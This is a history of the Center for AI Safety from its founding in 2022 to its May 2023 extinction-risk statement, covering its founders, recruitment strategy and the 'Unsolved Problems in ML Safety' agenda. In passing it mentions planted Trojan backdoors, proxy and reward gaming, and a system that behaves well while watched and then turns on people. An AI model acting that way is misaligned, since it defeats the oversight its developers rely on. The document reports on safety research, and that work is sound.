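# The Center for AI Safety's First Year, 2022 to May 2023

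## What was the Center for AI Safety before May 2023?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence and tries to bring more researchers into that work. Dan Hendrycks, then finishing a doctorate in computer science, and Oliver Zhang, who had been running research programmes for newcomers to the subject, founded it in 2022. Most people who know the name know it from a one-sentence public statement about human extinction in May 2023. For a year before that, CAIS was a small outfit with a narrower audience: the people who build AI systems, most of whom had never worked on safety. (It has no connection to Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", an account of how advanced AI might develop, which shares the initials.)

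### Machine learning and the people worried about it

A conventional computer program follows rules that someone wrote. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a training procedure that gradually adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. A model given enough labelled photographs can learn to label new ones. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, each transforming the output of the one before. It became the dominant approach after 2012, the year of AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on only two graphics processors. By 2022, developers were using thousands of processors to train a single model, and the best models could write code and explain jokes.

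Developers don't program a model's behaviour directly, so they often learn what it can do, or what is wrong with it, only by testing it. This already alarmed some researchers, who worried about existential risk, or x-risk, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They argued that a system far more capable than those of 2022 might pursue a goal its makers never intended, or that people might use it to do enormous harm.

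The worry was several years old and fairly well known. The paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in 2016, the same year the grantmaker Open Philanthropy made AI safety one of its focus areas, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. But in 2022 still only a small group of people worked on catastrophic risk. Many of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The ML community, the researchers in universities and companies who publish at the main machine learning conferences, was far larger and mostly worked on other things.

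Little passed between the two groups, though exactly how little is hard to measure. In *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, which announced a summer course for undergraduates, TW123, Dan H and colleagues (2022) wrote that they did not think any university then devoted several weeks to AI safety. (TW123 and Dan H are the forum usernames of Thomas Woodside, an early CAIS employee, and Hendrycks.) This was an impression, and they were recruiting students for their own course on the subject. There is firmer evidence from the course itself. It was meant to bring in more people, but 90% of the students who finished it had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, according to Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*.

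Hendrycks's name for the work that might join the two groups is ML safety: machine learning research that aims to make AI systems less hazardous, with most weight on long-term risks and on rare but severe ones. Hendrycks, in *ML Safety*, the outline of a talk, sorts its problems under four headings that come up throughout the history of CAIS:

- **Robustness** is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when something unusual happens or someone attacks it.
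- **Monitoring** is the detection of hazards in a model or its use, including hidden behaviour and unexpected abilities.
- **Alignment**, which other writers often use more broadly, here means reducing the hazards that come from a model pursuing the wrong goals.
- **Systemic safety** covers hazards in the setting where people use AI, and includes such things as better defences against hackers.

CAIS did both research and field-building from the start. Field-building means increasing the number, skill or resources of the people in a research field.

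### The founders and Woodside

Hendrycks came to AI through ethics. He grew up in a fundamentalist part of rural Missouri, and in high school he read *The Limits of Morality*, in which the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that people's moral obligations are far greater than they usually suppose. He has said that the book led him to work exceptionally hard. He considered proprietary trading, where he could have earned a lot of money to give away. Then Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, advised him to go into AI to reduce existential risk, and he did.

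He took his bachelor's degree at the University of Chicago in 2018 and his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, where Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt advised him. His most widely used work, the GELU, or Gaussian error linear unit, is unrelated to safety. He came up with it early on, during about a week he spent trying to improve AI models in general, hoping that a success would give him the freedom to choose his own research.

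The GELU is an activation function. Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs, weighted by numbers that the network learned in training, and passes the total through a fixed curve. Without a curve of some kind, a stack of layers could do nothing that a single layer could not. A popular earlier choice, the ReLU, returns the total *x* if it is positive and zero if it is not. The GELU is smoother:

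GELU(*x*) = *x* · Φ(*x*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below *x*. A large positive input passes through almost unchanged, and a large negative one comes out close to zero. In between, the function bends gradually, whereas the ReLU has a sharp corner. An input of 1 gives about 0.84, and an input of −1 gives about −0.16.

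Google's language model BERT, the image models known as Vision Transformers and OpenAI's GPT-3 all used the GELU, as Hendrycks's World Economic Forum biography, *Dan Hendrycks*, notes. The function was meant to improve AI's general capability, but Hendrycks would later press safety researchers to avoid making AI more capable as a side effect of their work.

After that week he turned to safety. Most of the safety community then focused on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, but Hendrycks chose deep learning more broadly for his doctorate. Much of his work consisted of benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a score that researchers use to compare models or methods. ImageNet-C tests whether image classifiers still work on degraded pictures. MMLU tests language models on exam questions from many subjects, and MATH tests them on competition mathematics.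 He also contributed the main baseline for out-of-distribution detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in a model's training data. ML researchers could use all of this without sharing his fears or knowing about them.

Zhang's experience was in organising. He had worked on hackathons and summer research programmes for the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. He and Viktor Warlop had also run the first round of SERI MATS, in which junior researchers attend a seminar and then do a project under an experienced mentor. ARM Fund's *Viktor Warlop, Oliver Zhang*, a note on why the fund paid for the second round, gives this history.

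Woodside studied computer science at Yale and, before joining CAIS, worked in machine learning engineering at start-ups and at NASA, according to CSET's *Thomas Woodside*, a biography from a Georgetown University research centre that later employed him. He worked at CAIS full time from its inception, then part-time while he finished his degree. In 2022 he and Hendrycks also wrote a series of posts on the reasoning behind CAIS's approach.

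### Formation in April 2022

CAIS formed in April 2022. It reported the month, but not the day, in its first tax return, whose text appears in Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* lists the same month but draws on the same return, so the two profiles are not independent sources.

Hendrycks probably finished his doctorate after the nonprofit was founded. TIME's 2023 profile *Dan Hendrycks* puts the founding after the doctorate, but the tax return is better evidence on this point, and in the spring of 2022 he still described himself as a final-year doctoral student.

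Work started at about the same time. On 4 May 2022 Woodside, Hendrycks, Zhang and three others announced the ML Safety Scholars Program, the summer course for undergraduates. Woodside wrote in a comment the next day that they had seen the need for it only a few weeks earlier, so the idea dates from around April. The group did not mention CAIS in the announcement, and they sent applicants with questions to Woodside's personal email address. Woodside named CAIS as the organiser in his report on the finished programme, which 63 students completed. It looks as though people who were already working together acquired a legal entity that spring and began to use its name in public a little later.

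CAIS reported five employees for 2022. Its tax return listed Hendrycks as president, working 40 hours a week and paid $119,465 for the year. Zhang was treasurer and Rune Kvist was a director, each working five hours a week without pay. Titles seem to have been used loosely, as Hendrycks is CEO in Woodside's report and "director" in his own biography.

### The mission in the autumn of 2022

The clearest account of how CAIS saw its purpose comes from a job advertisement that Zhang posted on 12 October 2022 in *Who's hiring?* (Buonanno and Lizka, 2022), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. The thread was meant for May to September, and Lorenzo Buonanno replied that few people were still looking at it.

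In the notice, the Center for AI Safety gave its mission as "to promote safety and x-risk in the broader ML community", presumably meaning concern about x-risk. It hoped that most ML researchers would know the case for worrying about AI, and that "a significant proportion" of them would make safety their own line of work. This is a demanding goal because, although a talk or a newsletter might familiarize researchers with the argument, the second part requires large numbers of people to change what they work on. The Center gave no figure for "significant" and set no date for reaching the goal.

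CAIS preferred the phrase "ML community" to "academia" because it wanted to reach researchers in companies as well as universities. Its October advertisement did not mention the general public or legislators, but that soon changed. In *AISN #28* (2023), a review of the following year, CAIS wrote that reducing the risks required both research and regulation, and it counted advocacy as one of three pillars of its work. Its current website, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, also includes advocating for safety standards in the mission. The 2022 tax return uses similar wording, including safety standards, but Cause IQ notes that the tax authorities received it only in November 2023, so the October advertisement is a more reliable guide to CAIS's aims in its first year.

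In the notice, CAIS said it conducted empirical safety research and ran field-building projects such as competitions, workshops, fellowships and summer programmes. By the end of the year, it had at least one of each. The competition asked entrants to detect Trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that appear only when a particular trigger is present. The workshop took place at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The fellowship was for philosophers, and CAIS wanted them to criticise and extend existing thinking about AI risk. The summer programme was ML Safety Scholars. CAIS was also doing research on Trojans, machine ethics, cooperation between AI systems, anomaly detection and forecasting.

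The notice advertised one research post, for a research engineer, and three other jobs: project manager, operations manager and chief of staff. All were full-time and in person in San Francisco. Filling all four would have nearly doubled the staff.

### Timeline to May 2023

Two projects associated with CAIS are older than the organisation. In 2021 Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published a research agenda, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", and Hendrycks started the ML Safety Newsletter. His summary of the agenda for Alignment Newsletter's *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk* began by stating the agenda's purpose, which was to make the case for safety to the broader machine learning research community. CAIS's mission in the October 2022 notice closely restates that purpose, so the nonprofit was built around an aim that predated it.

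The introductory course in ML safety became public on 6 August 2022, judging by the date of the post linked under *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*. In 2022, CAIS staff were also planning to give academics computing power and engineering help, but the cluster of processors did not open until 2023. By 9 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety had published five issues of an AI Safety Newsletter, a separate publication from the one Hendrycks began in 2021.

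| Period | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Before CAIS | 2021 | Hendrycks and three co-authors publish "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" |
| | 2021 | Hendrycks starts the ML Safety Newsletter |
| 2022 | April | CAIS forms |
| | 4 May | Woodside, Hendrycks, Zhang and others announce ML Safety Scholars |
| | Summer | ML Safety Scholars runs for ten weeks |
| | 6 August | The Introduction to ML Safety course becomes public |
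| | 12 October | Zhang posts the hiring notice |
| | During the year | CAIS hosts the Trojan Detection Competition and launches the Philosophy Fellowship |
| | Late in the year | CAIS holds the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS |
| Early 2023 | Early in the year | The compute cluster opens |
| | 9 May | The AI Safety Newsletter reaches its fifth issue |
| | 30 May | CAIS publishes a one-sentence statement, with prominent academics and industry leaders among its signatories, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority |

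## Why did it court mainstream machine learning researchers?

Hendrycks believed that making AI safe would take far more people than the small community already worried about extinction, and that most people with the right skills were working on other parts of machine learning. He proposed attracting them with good research problems and professional credit while saying little about extinction. He explained this plan in 2021, before CAIS existed. In 2022 he and Woodside added an account of how machine learning makes progress, which they used to judge what sort of safety work would last.

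### The argument of 2021

Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021) wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" for ML researchers. Hendrycks gave his reasons in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, whose readers already followed AI safety, so he could be frank with them about what the paper left out.

He thought ML systems would be unsafe if researchers left the agenda's many problems unsolved. Dealing with all of them would take thousands of people, so the main discussions of safety could not stay inside effective altruism. He wanted more than a third of the ML research community to work on safety and the field to take AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants.

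He offered no calculation behind the one-third target, but it was ambitious. Hendrycks went through the few thousand papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference by hand and judged about 2% of them to be related to safety, so reaching a third would mean multiplying that share by about sixteen. This was one person's count, and another reader might have defined "safety" differently. But even if he had missed half of the relevant papers, the target would have been about eight times the actual share.

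The center wanted thousands of people working on safety, rather than a few dozen brilliant ones, because Hendrycks expected safety to come from the rapid accumulation of small improvements. He doubted that "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" could produce enough of them. A larger community would also lower the cost of safety methods, making developers more willing to use them.

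Woodside, commenting as TW123, later said he disliked talk of "solving" the safety problem, because without a mathematical proof the work would never be finished and there would always be more reliability to gain. He doubted that the people who posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with the safety community, could supply that reliability by themselves, since they were few and had little money. DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and Meta could all spend much more on safety than they did, and he expected them to do so if they became concerned. Companies that cared might also adopt techniques that outside researchers had invented.

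Hendrycks also discussed how to recruit researchers. Much alignment research concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. He wrote that work only on AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics and many researchers in industry. He thought that people who would not work on existing risks would be even harder to interest in unfamiliar and unprecedented ones, so he planned to start with the existing risks. He would offer researchers interesting problems instead of philosophical arguments about alignment, and try to ensure that work on safer systems earned them prestige.

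Courting mainstream researchers required the people already in the field to be more respectful of them. Hendrycks accused the alignment community of "textbook territorialism". He thought it could not grow if its members sneered at people who worked on problems with both near-term and long-term uses, such as attacks that fool a model with specially designed inputs. In his view, it also needed to welcome very able researchers who didn't post on internet forums and had no interest in effective altruism.

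It also had to look beyond reinforcement learning. Safety researchers often studied agents in gridworlds, toy environments made of squares, or in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used for virtual robots. Most ML researchers worked on text or images and never used either. Hendrycks accepted that an existential catastrophe would probably involve a system that was good at making long sequences of decisions, but he thought researchers could often study the underlying problems better in other settings.

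Finally, he explained that the paper avoided "AGI" and similar phrases so as not to alienate readers. It hinted at existential risk or referred to "permanent catastrophe" instead. Its abstract said that ML systems were growing in size and being used in "high-stakes settings", which few ML researchers would have disputed.

Hendrycks described the same topic differently to his two audiences. An ML researcher could work on anomaly detection, which means spotting unusual inputs or behaviour, simply to make a model more reliable. In the newsletter, Hendrycks called it indispensable for catching deceptive or rogue AI systems and engineered microorganisms that threatened human survival. He said he would have enjoyed discussing this at length in the paper.

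### How easily were ML researchers put off?

Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that "safety" and "value alignment" were "generally toxic words" in machine learning. They traced the distaste for talk of AGI to the AI winters, when interest in the field collapsed after years of overpromising. They admitted that this account rested mainly on Hendrycks's personal experience, and said that nobody had surveyed experts about safety for a while.

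A fairly recent survey had more encouraging results. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports the answers of 524 people who had published at the top AI and ML conferences. A strong majority thought that AI safety research should have priority. Respondents could agree without committing to anything, and some may have been thinking of self-driving cars. But the result suggests that researchers resisted the topics of AGI and extinction more than safety as such.

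Gates and Burns (2022) tested this more directly in a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They asked 28 randomly selected authors from three leading ML conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety and rate, from 1 to 7, how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Participants tended to prefer technical pieces by ML researchers. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2021 agenda, and they ranked Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI last. In written comments, some complained of philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

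This supports Hendrycks less than it seems to, because the second-highest-rated material, Vael Gates's own talk, dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout. Participants gave it an average of 5.4, against 5.7 for Steinhardt's posts, and a reader who ran the numbers found that chance could easily explain the gap. Gates was reporting on interviews with about 100 AI researchers, so the audience heard its own objections discussed by someone who had listened to them. The sample was tiny, everyone went through the material in the same order, and the participants knew who had written what. The study is therefore weak evidence, but it gives more support to writing for ML researchers in their own terms than to avoiding the subject of extinction.

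### Metrics, simpler problems and tsunamis

Hendrycks and Woodside set out their wider reasoning in Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of posts they began in 2022. In the first post, they complained that mathematical safety research on hypothetical future systems had made little progress and gave newcomers few clear problems to work on, while safety research on deep learning at AI companies often also made models more capable. They proposed to complement both with an approach in which researchers would adopt the working habits of mainstream machine learning, avoid advancing general capabilities, and pay attention to the institutions around AI as well as the technology.

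In the second post, a guide to the field for outsiders, they argued that newcomers first had to understand how much depends on metrics. Once researchers have a score for a task, they can compare very different methods and detect small gains, and hundreds of people can build on each other's work without agreeing about much else. The best scores are automatic, because human judges are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Anyone who wanted the field to work on a new problem should therefore start by finding a good way to measure it.

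Hendrycks's recruitment plan was plausible because graduate students could try to beat the best score on a safety benchmark without having a view on whether AI might cause human extinction. If the benchmark measured the right thing, their work would still help make AI safer.

Most big problems are too hard to measure directly, so researchers look for simpler problems that resemble them closely enough to teach something about them. Hendrycks and Woodside called these microcosms. In their example, a designer who wants a racing bicycle to be aerodynamic on the road can start in a wind tunnel. The best-known microcosm in machine learning is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Few people care about sorting photographs of cats, but methods that do well on ImageNet have tended to do well on many other visual tasks. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that a microcosm could also be too simple,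 and that some gridworlds were.

Hendrycks and Woodside also concluded that people who wanted to make AI safer should invest in datasets, research communities and safety culture, because these survive what they called tsunamis, when a new method makes most earlier ones irrelevant. AlexNet did this to computer vision after 2012, and BERT did it to language processing a few years later. They asked readers to imagine someone in the late 2000s who cared about AI safety. Almost any technique that person invented would have been useless by 2022, but a good dataset might still have been in use, and a few students drawn into the subject might have become professors with students of their own.

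(Datasets wear out in another way. Leading models now score so highly on MMLU, Hendrycks's own test of exam questions, that it no longer separates them well.)

They used "safety culture" to mean specific habits as well as general concern. Woodside listed these habits: dwelling on possible failures, especially rare ones; distrusting simple explanations when something goes wrong; watching systems closely for unexpected behaviour; adapting quickly; and sharing news within an organisation without having to go through official reporting lines. He thought spreading them would help almost regardless of how AI developed.

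The guide also contained figures that are in tension with the call for thousands of recruits. Hendrycks and Woodside found that, among 26,381 researchers who had been first author of at least one paper at a top conference between 2016 and 2020, the top 1% had received 35.5% of the citations to such papers. Citations are a crude measure, but if influence is nearly that concentrated, it matters a great deal which researchers take up safety, and perhaps less how many do. They also observed that most leaders in older kinds of machine learning had failed to remain leaders in deep learning. If those researchers struggled to transfer their skills, outsiders with good intentions would probably struggle more, which was a reason to court researchers who were already good at deep learning.

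Prestige was a less reliable tool than Hendrycks's plan required. In machine learning it comes largely from getting papers into conferences, and the reviewing is erratic. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and each rejected 57% of the papers that the other had accepted. If the committees had decided at random, the figure would have been 77.5%. Hendrycks and Woodside described the experiment in their guide. They replied, in effect, that researchers write with the reviewers in mind whether or not the reviewers have good judgment, so the process influences what people work on.

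Morgan Rogers was unimpressed by the whole approach. Hendrycks and Woodside had argued that mathematical theory had contributed little to deep learning, and that computer vision had wasted years as a branch of applied mathematics. Rogers answered that the success of metrics in building capable systems was irrelevant to safety, unless one thought safety amounted to finding good metrics for safe behaviour. Rogers argued that people needed theory to spot risks that no benchmark covered. For example, theorists had described attacks on image classifiers before anyone tried them on real systems.

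Woodside agreed that a usable theory would give much firmer guarantees than trial and error, but thought the record made one unlikely. He added that anyone convinced that trial and error could never make AI safe should work on theory despite the poor odds. Rogers did not quite hold that view, but wanted some of the many people already doing experimental work to bring their experience to theory. Rogers's complaint is roughly that we can't be sure of what we can't measure, and the Pragmatic AI Safety method does not fully answer it.

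### The bet against reinforcement learning

In their one forecast specific enough to check, Hendrycks and Woodside suspected that large models would transform reinforcement learning, as they had already transformed language and vision. Reinforcement learning methods still needed careful tuning to work at all. Such a change might make the safety techniques researchers had built for them obsolete, so Hendrycks and Woodside thought deep learning was a safer bet.

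They were right about deep learning and about the effect of large models, but reinforcement learning remained in use. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that it had refined with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hendrycks (2023) described the usual procedure in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to researchers that February. People compare pairs of outputs, developers use the comparisons to train a second model to predict what people will prefer, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

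For the last step, OpenAI used PPO, an algorithm that nudges a model towards actions that have earned more reward than expected while limiting the size of each change. Hendrycks had mentioned PPO in 2021 as an example of a method most ML researchers did not use. Schulman, Hendrycks's co-author on the agenda, was PPO's lead inventor.

Reinforcement learning has become more important since then. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check. DeepSeek used an algorithm derived from PPO, and for one version of the model it skipped the usual preliminary training on worked examples. By 2026 reinforcement learning was a standard stage in training leading models.

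Training agents from scratch in small simulated worlds did fade, at least as the main route to more general AI, and safety methods that depended on a gridworld probably became unusable. But the central safety problem of reinforcement learning carried over to language models intact. This problem is proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a stand-in for the goal but fails at the goal itself. Hendrycks was working on benchmarks for it by the time of his 2023 talk. He and Woodside were more accurate in their general rule that well-defined problems outlive methods than in their guess about which methods would fade.

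### From philosophy to small improvements

In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (August 2022), Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, two members of the safety community, tried to describe every group working on technical alignment. Woodside replied to their entry on CAIS with a long comment, saying that its outreach was for people in industry as well as academics and that its research covered much more than robustness. Larsen and Lifland rewrote the entry. The correction about industry matters because, by Woodside's own argument, it was companies that had the money to spend on safety and the systems to apply it to.

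Woodside also set out how he thought CAIS's projects fitted together. He warned that Hendrycks had not reviewed the account and that it was unpolished, but it is the clearest one from that year. Safety research, he wrote, takes three forms:

- **Philosophising.** People think about what future systems might be like and work out which considerations matter. Many safety problems were still too vague for anything else, and CAIS had set up its Philosophy Fellowship for this reason.
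- **Concretisation.** Researchers turn an idea into something they can test on a real system, often a benchmark. Most of CAIS's own ML research was of this kind.
- **Iterative improvement.** Other researchers look for better and better methods on the concrete version. Most papers in machine learning do this, and Woodside saw the ML community as the obvious group to do it for safety.

CAIS would be "the glue" between them. Hendrycks's 2023 talk contains an example of the middle step. Safety researchers worry that an AI system might seek power, but power is a vague idea. One definition is the probability that an agent can achieve a wide variety of goals if it tries. Hendrycks granted that this had "a mathematical veneer", but he had no idea how to measure it. He turned instead to an agent's ability to affect how well others fare. He and his colleagues took text-based games and recorded, among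 other things, how much an agent's actions helped or harmed the other characters. Other researchers, even those who have read no philosophy, can then try to lower the resulting number without making the agent worse at the game.

### Would the work stay relevant?

Larsen and Lifland thought it was good to engage the ML community, but they worried about the competitions. Contestants trying to win might find methods that work on present-day models but would fail on AGI, because the prize rewards only how well a method works on present-day models.

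Woodside largely agreed. He replied that benchmark designers and grantmakers have to set incentives that reward only relevant work. If they do, competition is useful and the contestants' motives matter less. He did not mind if some of the resulting methods later stopped working, as long as others lasted. For the time being, he preferred to judge research by the further work it would lead to rather than by how directly it would help someone who had to build AGI today, though he accepted that direct usefulness would matter in the end.

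The reply was that setting the incentives correctly is the hard part, which seems right. A benchmark is a proxy for safety, and researchers under pressure to publish can game a proxy much as an AI system can. Woodside's answer relies almost entirely on a small number of benchmark designers, who must understand the dangers of future systems well enough to reproduce them fairly on a small scale. The discussion of the Trojans competition covers the dispute over whether CAIS managed this.

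A second worry was that researchers recruited without a concern for existential risk would not work on reducing it. One reader of Gates and Burns's study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, pointed out that the introductions most direct about existential risk were among the least popular. Gentler ones might persuade more people, but leave them working on topics that had little to do with survival. Another reader, in the discussion under the study, guessed that a typical ML researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on exactly as before.

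Woodside thought ML researchers had already produced work relevant to extinction risk by accident, and that they could produce more with better incentives. He also expected field-building to move them towards thinking explicitly about existential risk. In his view, the implicit approach was a first step, and someone still had to explain existential risk to researchers.

Hendrycks himself offered some evidence that terms drift in meaning. In February 2023 he complained that "safety" had at one point come to mean little besides self-driving cars. Some people then switched to "alignment", he said, but companies diluted that too, until it could mean getting a model to do whatever suited the business. He saw this as a general problem with influential words. It is a particular problem for a strategy that uses broad, respectable words to describe a narrower concern.

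The narrower concern had not spread far by itself either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts. (P(doom) is the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe.) Many respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had met few of the core ideas of AI safety. The survey doesn't show whether franker papers in 2021 would have changed that.

### Was it candid?

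The objection about honesty would apply even if the strategy worked. In the same discussion of Gates and Burns's study, one participant suggested introducing the subject as uncontroversially as possible, so that researchers might come round to the arguments about extinction in their own time. Another found this frightening, because if safety advocates chose their arguments for persuasiveness, the method would work equally well for a false conclusion.

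The first participant replied that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue. Drawing attention to a topic leaves people free to think about it and disagree, and is arguably more respectful than pushing them straight to a conclusion. The participant would have been happy for someone who dismissed existential risk to use the same approach in return.

Hendrycks's case is better than the general one in some ways. The problems in the agenda were real problems for existing systems, so researchers who took them up were not misled about what they were working on. He had also published his motives under his own name within weeks of the paper, but in a newsletter for safety enthusiasts. Someone who knew only the paper could not easily have told that fear of extinction had helped shape it, or have argued with that fear. He withheld something many of his readers would have wanted to know, though he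 didn't deceive them.

Some people in the safety community also raised a practical objection in 2022. They argued that ML researchers avoided the topic of AGI mostly for fear of seeming strange, and that more reassuring introductions would not change that. They thought worried people should keep stating their worries bluntly until the subject became normal.

### From hints to a public statement

In June 2022, within a few months of CAIS's formation, Hendrycks released *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a companion to the agenda that named existential risk in its title. It was an ordinary research paper in which a curious ML researcher could find the reasons the agenda had omitted.

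Hendrycks opened a talk in February 2023 with AI-powered weapons, bioweapons and the possibility of a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. He used the word "existential" within the first minute, whereas in 2021 the strongest phrase he and his co-authors had used was "permanent catastrophe". He also told the audience that a system might behave well while people were watching and then turn on them.

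The change was smaller than it sounds. Others at the workshop had spent the previous day on similar dangers, so he had less reason to fear putting anyone off. Most of the talk listed experiments that his listeners could start straight away. He praised research on Trojans for hitting "the sweet spot", since it was useful against both existential threats and lesser present-day ones. He still had two versions, but now he offered both to the same audience. At the end he recommended the 2021 agenda first, and then *X-Risk Analysis* as the version "for the spicier people".

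The main change came on 30 May 2023, when CAIS published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Hendrycks had kept that subject implicit even in a technical paper in 2021, but CAIS was now raising it with newspapers and governments. At the end of the year, CAIS wrote that the statement had brought extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window", the range of opinions that people can express in public without seeming absurd. CAIS was judging its own work, but the statement clearly reached people in power. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to it directly, and the president of the European Commission quoted it in full in her annual address.

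CAIS went on to do much ordinary policy work in 2023. It advised the British government's AI task force on the scientific part of that year's AI Safety Summit and sent the American government a proposed framework for regulation. By its own count, it also had more than 50 major media engagements unconnected with the statement. TIME's profile of Hendrycks that year listed informing policymakers and the public among his main activities, along with research and field-building. In 2024 CAIS's lobbying affiliate co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it.

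One could read all this as the second half of the 2021 plan, which was to interest researchers in familiar risks first and then raise unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks had said that the first step would make the second easier. But ChatGPT came out between the two steps, and afterward many people who had never seen a safety benchmark were ready to hear that AI might be dangerous. CAIS might have found signatories in 2023 even without the first step. It kept courting researchers when it took up politics. In the same year, it helped run ML safety socials at two of the main conferences, and about 300 researchers came to each.

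## What did "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" ask researchers to solve?

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) gave machine learning researchers twelve problems to work on. They sorted the problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and a fourth area that they first called "External Safety" and later renamed "Systemic Safety". Hendrycks and Steinhardt were at Berkeley, Schulman was at OpenAI, and Carlini, known for breaking other people's defences against attacks on neural networks, was at Google. They released the paper in September 2021 and revised it until June 2022.

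The areas follow from a way of thinking about risk that safety engineers use. In simplified form:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" used a wet floor as an example. People who heed a warning sign have less exposure to it, and young adults are less vulnerable to a fall than old people. In the same way, monitoring reduces exposure to hazards from AI, and robustness reduces vulnerability to them. Systemic safety changes the surroundings, as a fan does when it dries the floor. Alignment makes the AI system itself less hazardous. Hendrycks said in his 2023 talk that the system would then still be safe in the end if some of the other controls failed.

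"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argued that no single area would be enough. A well-aligned system could still go wrong in a situation nobody had foreseen, or an attacker could take over the computer it ran on.

The paper left the links between its problems and human extinction implicit. Hendrycks explained them in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter in October 2021. The following June, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) explained them more fully in *Open problems in AI X-Risk* and included the objections they had heard to each area.

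### The case against waiting

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" devotes much of its introduction to arguing that safety work should start early. It cites a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, in which F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller estimated that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions are made early in a system's development. Frola and Miller were writing about aircraft, so their figure is only weak evidence about neural networks. The Internet is a closer comparison. Its designers built an academic tool without security in mind, and after decades of patches its defences are still incomplete.

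People also need time to find the flaws in safety methods. In the nineteenth century, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and no one found the flaw for years. Experts could miss a flaw in a new safety method for just as long, so their approval is weak evidence that it works until people have spent years trying to break it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also did not expect ordinary software engineering to help much. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code, but a neural network's behaviour comes from all the numbers it learned in training acting together, and a short patch won't make it free of errors.

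"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gave competition as its last reason. Boeing made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals, and it pressured inspectors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The paper warned that AI companies might cut corners in the same way and that regulators might act only after a disaster. If researchers had safety methods ready beforehand, companies could adopt them more cheaply and regulators could set stricter but less intrusive standards.

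The Boeing example doesn't quite support this, because aviation already had a large and experienced safety profession, and Boeing cut corners anyway. The example supports having independent inspectors at least as much as it supports doing more research.

### What had changed since 2016

Schulman and Steinhardt had also helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. That paper used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, stopping a system from gaming its reward, supervising it when frequent human checking is impractical, letting it explore safely, and making it cope with inputs unlike those in training.

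"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" covers most of these problems, though it reduces supervision to a few sentences. Its additions come largely from the arrival of very large models such as GPT-3, which turned out to have abilities their makers had not planned. Hendrycks and colleagues also added the setting in which people use AI. They left out policy, privacy and fairness, which they supported but considered outside the paper's scope.

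Hendrycks told readers of the Alignment Newsletter that he had begun collecting ideas for the paper five years earlier. He thought a version written in autumn 2020 would have been much more confused, because he needed about a year after GPT-3 to get his bearings. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2023) called the paper "Concrete Problems in ML Safety", apparently confusing its title with that of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

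### Robustness: rare events and deliberate attacks

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" asked researchers to build systems that can handle rare situations. A self-driving car, for example, may encounter a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden by a branch, on the side of a bus, or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each of these is rare, but there are so many kinds of rare case that a car will keep encountering them. Statisticians call this a long tail. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted systems to withstand Black Swans, extreme events that nothing in past experience would lead anyone to expect. They gave the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes.

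"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed that researchers build tests with simulated shocks that would be hard even for people. It also drew attention to what it called competent errors. For example, a digital assistant could know how to book a flight with a credit card but book one to the wrong city.

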